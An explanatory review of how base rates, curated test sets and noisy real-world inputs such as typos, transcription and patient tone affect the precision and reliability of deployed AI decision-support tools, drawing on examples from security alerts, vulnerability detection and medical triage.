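# Evaluating deployed AI systems on realistic noisy inputs, and the costs of false positives

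## Flags, errors and base rates

Many organisations now use AI to sort through more material than their staff could read. A hospital system monitors patients' records and warns a nurse that someone may be developing sepsis. A security product picks suspicious events out of a company's logs, and a language model summarises a long case file for a benefits officer. Developers usually measure such systems before release on a curated test set, made up of examples that someone selected, cleaned or balanced. In use, the systems process production data, which is whatever happens to arrive. It includes messages full of typing errors and records with gaps, and most items have nothing wrong in them. Researchers who evaluate deployed systems want to know how closely performance on this data matches the test score, and what consequences the mistakes have. Much of their attention goes to false positives,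 the warnings and statements that a system should not have made. Even when a system tested well, these can far outnumber the correct ones, mostly because so few items have anything wrong in them.

The systems at issue are decision-support tools, which flag, rank, recommend or summarise for a person who then decides. A spam filter that deletes mail on its own is not one. American medical law draws a similar line. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal category of medical devices, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation themselves and need not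 rely primarily on it. They can do this only if they have time to check, and how much time they need depends on how many flags turn out to be wrong.

### The measures

A tool's decision about whether to flag an item has four possible outcomes. The tool may flag a real case (a true positive) or flag something harmless (a false positive, or false alarm). It may also pass over a real case (a false negative, or miss) or leave a harmless item alone (a true negative).

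Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, or 100% minus the specificity. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. A false positive rate of 5% means that the tool flags 5% of the harmless items, not that 5% of its flags are wrong. Reviewers see only the flagged items, so their experience of the tool depends on its precision.

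Most tools compute a score for each item and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless items, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

The remaining quantity is a property of the work and not of the tool. The base rate is how common real cases are among all the items the tool sees. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, ties it to the other measures:

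precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all items that are both real cases and flagged. The second product in the bracket is the share that are harmless but flagged. When real cases are rare, nearly all items are harmless, so even a small false positive rate can make the second product much larger than the first.

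### One tool, four results

A hypothetical company receives customer messages about everything from late deliveries to lost passwords. Occasionally a message reports a safety fault, such as an overheating charger, and staff need to see it quickly. The company buys a tool that flags these reports with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The vendor measured both rates on a test set of 500 real reports and 500 harmless messages. The tool flagged 450 of the real reports and 25 of the harmless messages, so its precision was 94.7%.

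The company receives 10,000 messages a week, and 1% of them report a fault. If the tool works as well as it did in the test, it catches 90 of the 100 real reports. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 messages, or 495. Staff therefore open 585 messages to find 90 real reports, a precision of 15.4%.

Real customers also paste in old email threads, misspell the product's name and send half a sentence from a phone. Suppose these noisy inputs cut sensitivity to 80% and specificity to 90%. The tool now raises 80 true flags and 990 false ones a week, so precision drops to 7.5%.

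| Setting | Real reports | Harmless messages | True flags | False flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, clean messages | 500 | 500 | 450 | 25 | 50 | 94.7% |
| Balanced test, noisy messages | 500 | 500 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 88.9% |
| A week of use, performance as tested | 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15.4% |
| A week of use, noisy messages | 100 | 9,900 | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7.5% |

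The fall from 94.7% to 15.4% comes entirely from the lower base rate, and the further fall to 7.5% comes from worse performance. Cleaner inputs or a better model might reverse the second fall, but fully restoring the tested performance would only bring the figure back to 15.4%.

The second row of the table describes a test that the vendor could have run but didn't. Adding noise while keeping the half-and-half mix would have lowered precision by only about six points, but in a week of real use the same deterioration doubles the false flags and halves precision. Most of the drop in precision comes from lower specificity. A drop in sensitivity alone would have reduced precision from 15.4% to 13.9%, while a drop in specificity alone would have reduced it to 8.3%.

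Equivalently, the ratio of true flags to false flags is the ratio of real cases to harmless items times a multiplier, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the clean tool, the multiplier is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. A balanced test therefore yields 18 true flags for each false one, while a stream with one real report per 99 harmless messages yields 18 true flags for every 99 false ones. For half the flags in that stream to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 99, which at 90% sensitivity requires a false positive rate of about 0.9%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives nearly the same example for detectors of AI-generated images, where a 1% base rate, 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate mean that only about 48% of flags are correct.

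The multiplier also explains why a test with the wrong base rate can still rank tools properly. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared AI tools that flag fabricated references in scientific papers for a person to check. More than half of the references in their main test sets were fabricated. At a 2% base rate, which they consider realistic for a conference, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent tools, would have a precision of only about 16%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about 4%. Varying the base rate between 1% and 5% changed every tool's precision but left their order essentially unchanged. Ranking by precision doesn't show how many fabrications a tool catches, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more precise because it flagged only 5% of genuine references, but it caught fewer than half of the fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fabricated references but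 also flagged 41% of the genuine ones.

### Does the formula hold on real data?

Checking the formula on real data requires knowing which flags were false, and Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they could. Their detector is no workplace tool. It scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and takes each one as the mark of an official economic announcement. Published calendars then show whether an announcement took place. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates:

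- On the US central bank's own meeting calendar every date had an announcement, and precision was 100%.
- On the first Fridays of each month 82% of dates had one, and precision was 91%.
- On the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month about 10% did, and precision was 18%.

Someone who averaged the detector's results on the first two sets would have expected about 95% precision on the third. The formula, with the third set's own base rate and sensitivity, gives 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%. The detector's false positive rate was 36%, which means it accepted more than a third of uneventful dates. It still achieved a perfect score on the central bank's calendar because that calendar contained no uneventful dates. As Huang and colleagues point out, a test made up almost entirely of real cases gives almost no evidence about false alarms.

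A balanced test does better, but it can still have too few harmless examples to estimate the false positive rate precisely. The message tool wrongly flagged 25 of 500 harmless messages, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 3% to 7%. With 9,900 harmless messages a week, that means between roughly 300 and 700 false flags.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to another. Medical statisticians usually treat them as stable properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does too, but notes that study design and the population can make them vary with how common a disease is. They also varied in the price data, where the detector caught 90% of announcements on the central bank's calendar but only about two thirds in the set where announcements were rare. The customer-message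 example simplifies by treating the base rate first and performance second. In practice the two usually change together, and evaluators have to measure performance again in the new setting to separate their effects.

### Axelsson's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which is about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. It opens with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. This is because among 10,000 people the test will flag the one patient and also about 100 healthy people. Most people guess a far higher chance, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

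Axelsson imagines a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He supposes two attempted intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, so the base rate is 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on just one in 100,000 harmless events, only about 66% of its alarms are true. With a more believable sensitivity of 70%, the figure is 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, which is still a specificity of 99.9%, the operator faces about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Precision is then around 2%, and Axelsson remarks that nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

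Sensitivity has little effect on these calculations. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that the number of false alarms should be judged against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of harmless events that could have triggered an alarm. In published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. A few came close to meeting it, though he doubted how well results from simulated or narrowly chosen traffic would carry over to real use.

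The argument has weaknesses, most of which Axelsson acknowledges. He had no measured base rate, so he used his own estimate. He also treated all intrusions as one kind of event and had to decide how many log records make up one event. These weaknesses don't affect the conclusion much, because intrusions would have to be hundreds or thousands of times more common than he estimated before a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 seemed acceptable.

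Later evidence supports Axelsson's argument. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited it and found that the field still lacked a clear idea of what a low false alarm rate is. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts each day, and 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason, and whether those count as false positives depends on the definition. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, treat a 0.01% figure from one large centre as modern confirmation of Axelsson. That figure is the precision of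 the detection rules, not the base rate of attacks in the logs. However, it becomes the base rate for any AI tool that the centre adds to screen the alerts, so the same arithmetic applies to that tool.

### Good scores, wrong flags

Accuracy, the share of all items that a tool gets right, hides the problem almost completely. The message tool is right about 92.5% of messages on the balanced test and about 95% in a week of use, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply, because nearly all the messages are now harmless and the tool correctly leaves most of those unflagged. A tool that never flags anything would be more accurate still, at 99%, because its accuracy is one minus the base rate, as Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) note in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*.

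AUROC is a subtler measure, and developers often prefer it because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless item; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. All such curves end at the point where the tool flags everything and so catches everything. (Call anything with a large red nose a clown, Axelsson notes, and you will find all the clowns, and Rudolph the reindeer.)

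That definition does not include the base rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the false positive rate, which divides the number of false flags by the total number of harmless items and so can be small even when there are many false flags, if that total is huge. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate, with the threshold set at the score of each real case in turn. If the message tool has an AUROC of 0.98, which would fit its other figures, then on average 2% of the harmless messages rank above a real report. That is 10 messages in a test with 500 harmless ones, and 198 in a week with 9,900.

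A common remedy is to use the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity instead, which *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* recommends as often more informative when cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute that rarity makes it the better measure for comparing models. In their analysis, it gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring items, which suits only some uses, however rare the cases are. Choosing models by this measure can also favour groups of people in whom the condition is more common. Their objection seems sound for choosing between models in the abstract, but it matters less to someone who knows the threshold and the base rate and can work out precision directly.

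A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false flags when the condition it looks for is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that doctors monitor because it occasionally turns into cancer. The best of the 11 entries had an AUROC of 0.920. About 12% of the images in the full test set showed such changes, and at the threshold that caught 90% of them, the entry's precision was 32%. The organisers then resampled the images to 100 healthy for each diseased one, their estimate of the ratio in routine practice. At the same 90% sensitivity, precision fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false flags for each correct one, and no other team did better.

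## How the choice of test examples changes the score

The organisers of the Barrett's contest changed only the mix of healthy and diseased images, so sensitivity stayed at 90% and only precision fell. Most other choices in assembling a test set also change sensitivity and specificity, because they change which real cases and harmless items the tool has to tell apart. Bayes' theorem can't correct for that, so using it with rates measured on easy examples will give a precision that is too high, even with the right base rate.

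Balancing the classes in a test set raises precision and every score that depends on it. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) tested programs that predict which code changes will introduce a security flaw, using both a nearly balanced set and realistic streams of changes to the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. The area under the precision-sensitivity curve was 89% to 98% lower on the realistic streams. This drop partly reflects the rarity of flawed changes, because even random guessing scores about 0.53 on this measure when 53% of the changes are flawed, and close to zero when hardly any are.

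### Spectrum bias

*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) examines why so many promising medical tests had turned out to be useless. One of the two main causes it identifies is that studies had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers can produce excellent figures for a test that fails on patients whose illness is mild or whose symptoms have some other cause. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

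In the hypothetical example below, a blood test flags a fixed share of each of four groups. A study recruits only the two extreme groups, but the clinic sees all four.

| Group | Share flagged | People in the study | People in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 95% | 100 | 40 |
| Early disease | 50% | 0 | 60 |
| Healthy | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| Another illness with similar symptoms | 30% | 0 | 60 |
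| **Sensitivity** | | **95%** | **68%** |
| **Specificity** | | **95%** | **80%** |

The test is as accurate as before on each kind of patient, but sensitivity drops by 27 points and specificity by 15. The multiplier, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, falls from 19 to 3.4. AUROC would fall too, because the scores of people with early disease overlap more with those of people with other conditions.

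A test set like this can come about without any cheating. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, warns about studies that recruit people with a disease separately from people without it. Such studies start from people whose status is already known, and those people tend to be clear-cut cases. The vendor of the customer-message tool could easily have done the same by taking its 500 real reports from a folder of faults that staff had recognised. That folder would contain few of the vague half-sentences that staff overlooked.

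### Missing and repeated records

Developers often drop records that are incomplete or that experts can't agree on. Dropping the disputed ones removes borderline cases, so it raises sensitivity and specificity in the same way as a narrow spectrum. Dropping incomplete ones can also inflate the score, because it leaves out inputs that the tool can't read. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the omission of uninterpretable results among the biases in studies of new X-ray and scanning methods. Suppose that 100 patients have a tumour and 20 of their scans are too blurred to read. If a tool finds 72 tumours in the other 80 scans, a study that leaves out the blurred ones reports a sensitivity of 90%, although the tool found tumours in only 72 of the 100 patients.

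The clinic still has to handle the blurred scans. If the tool gives no result for them, it finds the tumour in 72 of every 100 patients who have one, compared with the published 90. If it flags every blurred scan for a doctor to look at, sensitivity rises to 92%, but every healthy patient with a blurred scan becomes a false positive. If specificity is 95% on readable scans and blurring is equally common among healthy patients, overall specificity would fall to 76%.

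Test examples that also appear in the training data raise the score because a model can answer them from memory. If a test has 100 real cases and 19 are copied from the training data, a model that has memorized those 19 and catches 40 of the 81 new ones has a measured sensitivity of 59%, although it catches only 49% of the new cases. Copies of harmless items raise specificity in the same way. Near-copies are harder to find and can have the same effect. For example, programmers may fix one mistake in several places, and some of the fixes may end up in the test set and the rest in the training set.

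### PrimeVul

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found several of these faults in data used to train and test models that detect security flaws. The models receive one function, a self-contained block of code, and label it vulnerable or harmless. In one popular data set, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test portion were exact copies of training examples. Another, BigVul, labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable. Programmers often change other code at the same time, and only about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. Because the data was split randomly, a model could also train on later code and be tested on earlier code.

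Their replacement, PrimeVul, labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed or if the public vulnerability database identifies it. Ding and colleagues removed duplicates, trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%. They also kept vulnerable functions rare, at 2.7% of the test set. For some of the vulnerable functions, they added a pair test in which a model sees the function and its repaired version separately and has to flag only the vulnerable one.

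The table gives their results for StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only when both are high.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.5% or less | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 30.9% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
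| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 10.4% | 2.3% |

The fall in F1 from 68% to 3% became the best-known result, but it somewhat exaggerates the effect of cleaning the test, because the model had learned from BigVul's faulty labels. The drop to 18% after retraining is a fairer comparison. Some of that drop is due to the base rate, since about 6% of BigVul's functions are labeled vulnerable, according to *From Lab to Reality* (2025). But the last two columns don't depend on the base rate, and they fell by two thirds or more. Accuracy hardly changed, and a program that called every function harmless would have scored 97.3% on PrimeVul, higher than both results.

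### Newer models on realistic code

GPT-4, the largest model in the 2024 study, got 12.9% of the pairs right when prompted to reason step by step. Models from 2025 and 2026 do about as badly when they see only the function and have to give a verdict. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 200 PrimeVul pairs. The models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25%. The models score lower because they usually give the same answer for both versions of a function.

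F1 scores on this and five similar test sets were much higher, at 36% to 68%. But a model that flags everything in a balanced set has an F1 of 67%. In these results, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions of a pair and had almost no relation to how many pairs the model got right.

Lbath and Amini (*REVA*, 2026) did somewhat better by training a small classifier on the internal states of open models. It correctly labelled 60% of PrimeVul's paired test functions, where guessing gives 50%, but still flagged 40% of the harmless ones. The same method had reached 66% on held-out portions of the older data. They think the difference probably comes from the shift to newer code, which a random split would have hidden.

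All this is weak evidence about whether current AI can find security flaws in practice. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that for more than 90% of functions in the most popular data sets, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs is vulnerable only if another part of the program can set that input to zero. They also showed that a model that only counted words scored about as well as specialised detectors. A model tested on functions alone can therefore score well by using irrelevant clues, or score badly because it lacks information it would have in real use.

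Results are more mixed when models have access to a whole project. In *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models search seven widely used projects that automated testing had covered for five to eight years. Their system, which reports a flaw only after triggering it by running the program, found 19 previously unknown flaws. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents published descriptions of recent flaws and asked them to locate the code responsible. The best agent succeeded with seven of the 31 hardest. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues counted successes without knowing how many flaws remained, while Ji and colleagues picked out the flaws with the longest path through the code, didn't let the agents run anything, and used none of the strongest models.

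### One try per question

Most tests ask a model each question once. This doesn't bias the average score, but it doesn't show how consistent the answers are. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions scores 97% on a single try and also gets 97% right four times in a row. A model that fails any question 3% of the time, at random, has the same single-try score but gets only 89% right four times in a row, and its users can't learn which questions to avoid.

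*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model had several tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across all the repeats and variants. The same five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they lacked consistency rather than ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, which suggests that a text-only tool may be more consistent than the 86% implies.

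Small differences between models are also unreliable when each model gets only one try at each example. Cichoń and Dmitruk considered a three-point gap on a 200-pair test to be within the noise, even though they took the majority of three answers.

### Tests built from failures

The 86% also reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. They started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This excluded easy questions that no model ever fails, which are common in ordinary use.

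*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from 2025, excluded every question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed that step, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The best model at launch scored 8.3%. This filtering made a low first score inevitable, however well the models could answer expert questions in general. The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) also warn that a question might stump a model without testing advanced knowledge.

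Building a test from a model's failures can even make an equally good new model look better. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and chance alone decides which ones it gets wrong. It will fail about 100. If those questions become the test, the model's recorded answers score zero, but it would get about 90% right on a second attempt. A new model that was no better would also score about 90%, which would look like a large improvement over the recorded zero.

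A test's answer key can also make a system look worse than it is. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to find bugs in 20 software projects and compared the findings with the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those fixes. But a panel of AI judges, which largely agreed with a human grader, rated about 85% of the findings it checked as real bugs, so the low match rate mostly reflects which bugs the maintainers chose to fix.

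### What curated tests are good for

In a curated test, clear-cut cases, dropped records and leaked copies make a tool look better than it is, while a set of past failures makes it look worse. Some results are still useful if the company knows which way they are biased. A tool that misses a third of the most obvious fault reports will not do better on vague ones, so the company can reject it without collecting realistic data. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) similarly recommends using public benchmarks to rule out models that are clearly too weak and to notice when a new version has got worse.

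Curated tests can also include pairs of examples that a random sample of real code would rarely contain. PrimeVul pairs a flawed function with its repaired version. The repair is the only difference between the two, so a model that gives both the same answer has not responded to the flaw.

Test examples that staff gather or write themselves are most useful for dangers that are rarely reported. If one customer message in 100,000 reports a fire, a company that gets 10,000 messages a week will receive about five such reports a year and need almost 20 years to collect 100. Staff could gather or write 100 in a few days and test whether the tool catches them. They would still have to measure false alarms on ordinary messages, but they already have plenty of those.

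## How noisy inputs change a system's answers

Fault reports that staff write for a test will probably be clearer than the ones customers send. Customers mistype words, apologise for complaining and forget to say which product they own. A tool that detects a report of an overheating charger in a tidy sentence may miss it in a customer's message, or may flag harmless messages because the writer sounds upset.

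### Kinds of noise

Suppose a customer wants to tell the company, "My X2 charger gets too hot to touch." Different kinds of noise could affect the report in these ways:

| Kind of noise | What the tool receives | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "My X2 chrager gets to hot to tuoch" | Flag it |
| Tone or hedging | "Sorry, this is probably silly, but my X2 charger gets too hot to touch" | Flag it |
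| Irrelevant context | The same sentence below six forwarded emails about a late delivery | Flag it |
| Transcription errors | A voicemail transcript: "My ex to charger gets too hot to touch" | Flag it, and check the product |
| Missing facts | "It gets too hot to touch" | Flag it, and ask which product |
| Truncated record | "My X2 charger gets" | Ask for the rest |
| Outdated record | The clean sentence, with an account that still lists the customer's old charger | Flag it, and check the account |

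Typing errors, tone and irrelevant context don't change the facts in an input, so the tool's answer should stay the same. When facts are missing or a record is truncated, the best response may be to ask a question. If the tool gives the same confident answer with or without the important facts, that answer is probably a guess. Outdated records are harder to catch than truncated ones, because an old address or medication list looks just like a current one.

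### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test alters an input's form, keeps its meaning and checks whether the output changes. The company could run one like this:

1. Take messages that staff have already labelled.
2. Choose one kind of noise and write a rule for it, such as swapping two letters in one word out of ten. For tone, researchers usually have a language model rewrite each message under fixed instructions.
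3. Check that each altered message still means the same, and repair or drop those that don't.
4. Run the tool on both versions with the same settings, then run it on the original version again as a control.
5. Compare the answers pair by pair, counting those that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

The control matters because many models don't give the same answer every time. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran the same clean questions twice in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, and 7.5% of the answers changed, even though the models always picked the most likely next word.

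Comparing the answers to each message with and without noise shows changes that average accuracy doesn't. Suppose typing errors in 1,000 messages turn 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only two points, but 100 customers get a different answer. If 75 answers also change when the tool runs again on unchanged messages, the typing errors may account for only about 25 of the 100.

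The third step is the hardest, though some checks are automatic. Hu and colleagues kept typing errors out of numbers so that the answers to arithmetic questions wouldn't change, and they used an AI judge to decide whether each rewritten question kept its original meaning. The judge's decisions made a large difference for one kind of rewriting, in which a simulated dictation tool compressed what the speaker had said. Accuracy fell by 24% in relative terms across all of these questions, but by 15% across those whose meaning the judge considered unchanged.

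Experts can also review the rewrites. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn 60 medical case descriptions into messages a patient might write. A physician who had not seen the tested models' answers then compared each message with its source. Eight messages changed the urgency or content of the case, and four of those softened the signs of an emergency. Without the review, a model that responded correctly to the milder wording would have looked unreliable.

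A tool that never flags anything can pass a perturbation test, because it gives the same answer to every version of every message, but it is useless. A single right answer doesn't show that a model is reliable either. In an example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), a small model solved a maths problem correctly but answered only two of seven rewordings correctly.

### Typing and speech

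Typing errors do more harm than other kinds of untidy text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models that sort short requests by what the user wants. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean text, lower-case letters made no measurable difference and missing punctuation made hardly any. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by about two points. Typing errors lowered them more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as many points as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test used one random set of errors in 500 requests, but the result means that noise can change which tool is best. In contrast, a different base rate barely changed the ranking of Kim and colleagues' reference checkers.

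In Hu and colleagues' tests of small open models, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, and then fell. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in a few words than when they were spread out. Three errors in each of 20% of words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%, probably because a reader can use context to guess a word with one wrong letter but not a word with three.

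Typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 3% in relative terms, and spoken-style versions lowered it by almost 10%, though speech was no worse than typing on multiple-choice questions. Deleting hesitations such as "um" from a conversational transcript recovered none of the lost accuracy, so they were not the main cause. The compressed dictation lowered accuracy the most. A clean-looking transcript can therefore be a worse input than a rambling one if the software that cleaned it up also removed information needed for the answer.

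These transcripts were simulated, mostly by a language model that rewrote written questions in a spoken style, so they contain few of the mishearings that real speech recognition produces. Programmers who dictate to coding assistants also encounter these mishearings. Hu and colleagues cite work by Havare and others (2026) in which transcription dropped underscores and replaced code terms with similar-sounding words, and models then misunderstood the code.

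It is unclear whether reasoning at length before answering helps newer models handle typing errors. Hu and colleagues found that such reasoning recovered almost all the accuracy lost to these errors. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard errors in its thinking mode, more than any other leading system tested, although that mode was about as accurate as the standard mode on clean text. These results are hard to reconcile because the two studies used different models and errors, and the 2026 study used samples of only 100 questions.

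Noise also affects how far a company can trust a tool's confidence. Some companies let a tool act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send everything else to staff. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set such thresholds using clean requests, with a target of 95%. All the systems tested met the target on other clean requests but missed it on noisy ones.

### Tone

A nervous patient and a blunt one who describe the same symptoms should get the same advice. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sense and Sensitivity* with 6,232 versions of 1,954 clinical cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the altered versions. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient's message more colourful, with words like "really" and "very", or more uncertain, with words like "maybe" and "a bit".

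Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, producing 7,356 annotations. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original version of a case counted as correct.

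GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and the physicians' by about half as much. On posts from a Reddit medical forum, for example, GPT-4o fell from 89.9% to 79.8% and the physicians from 88.1% to 83.1%. Some of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring, because their answers to the original cases, but not the altered ones, helped to decide what was correct.

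The rewriting might also have changed what some patients needed, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. This removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of rewriting. The table gives the remaining change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four types of rewriting.

| | Overall | Visit | Test or referral | Manage at home |
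|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −12.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians' row is close to zero because the study kept only cases where their majority answer had not changed. The models still changed their answers on those cases. GPT-4o's average loss was modest, but it lost 9.4 points on the question about visits from uncertain wording alone. MedGemma looks stable, but its accuracy on the original cases was only 74%, lower than if it had always given the more common answer. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the same yes or no from physicians doesn't prove that two versions of a case are medically equivalent.

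Many of the models' errors were false positives. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, even on the original cases, and altered wording often made this worse. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and neither the physicians nor any of the five models recommended a test or referral. In a version reworded to sound uncertain, the patient "might" have diarrhoea and constipation, and the lunch was "possibly" spicy. The physicians' answer stayed the same, but all five models recommended a test, a referral or a similar resource. If a clinic followed such advice, anxious patients would get more unnecessary tests than confident ones with the same symptoms.

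Hedging sometimes had the opposite effect. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week, and the uncertain version mostly just added "some" and "likely". The physicians still wanted to see this patient and order a test or referral, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations. A company therefore can't correct for tone by making the tool uniformly more or less cautious.

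All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have done better on a related test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both as formal descriptions and as patient-style messages. The patient-style wording raised scores from 81.8% to 84.4% when the models had to choose one of four levels of urgency, but lowered them from 80.6% to 78.7% when the models answered in their own words.

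The newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but the test was also easier, because the rewrites kept every fact and the physician had replaced any that changed a case's urgency. For 24 of the 60 cases, either of two neighbouring urgency levels counted as correct, which would hide some changes in the models' advice. Outside medicine, *Humanity's First Exam* shows that even the best models of late 2026 are not fully consistent across close variants of a question.

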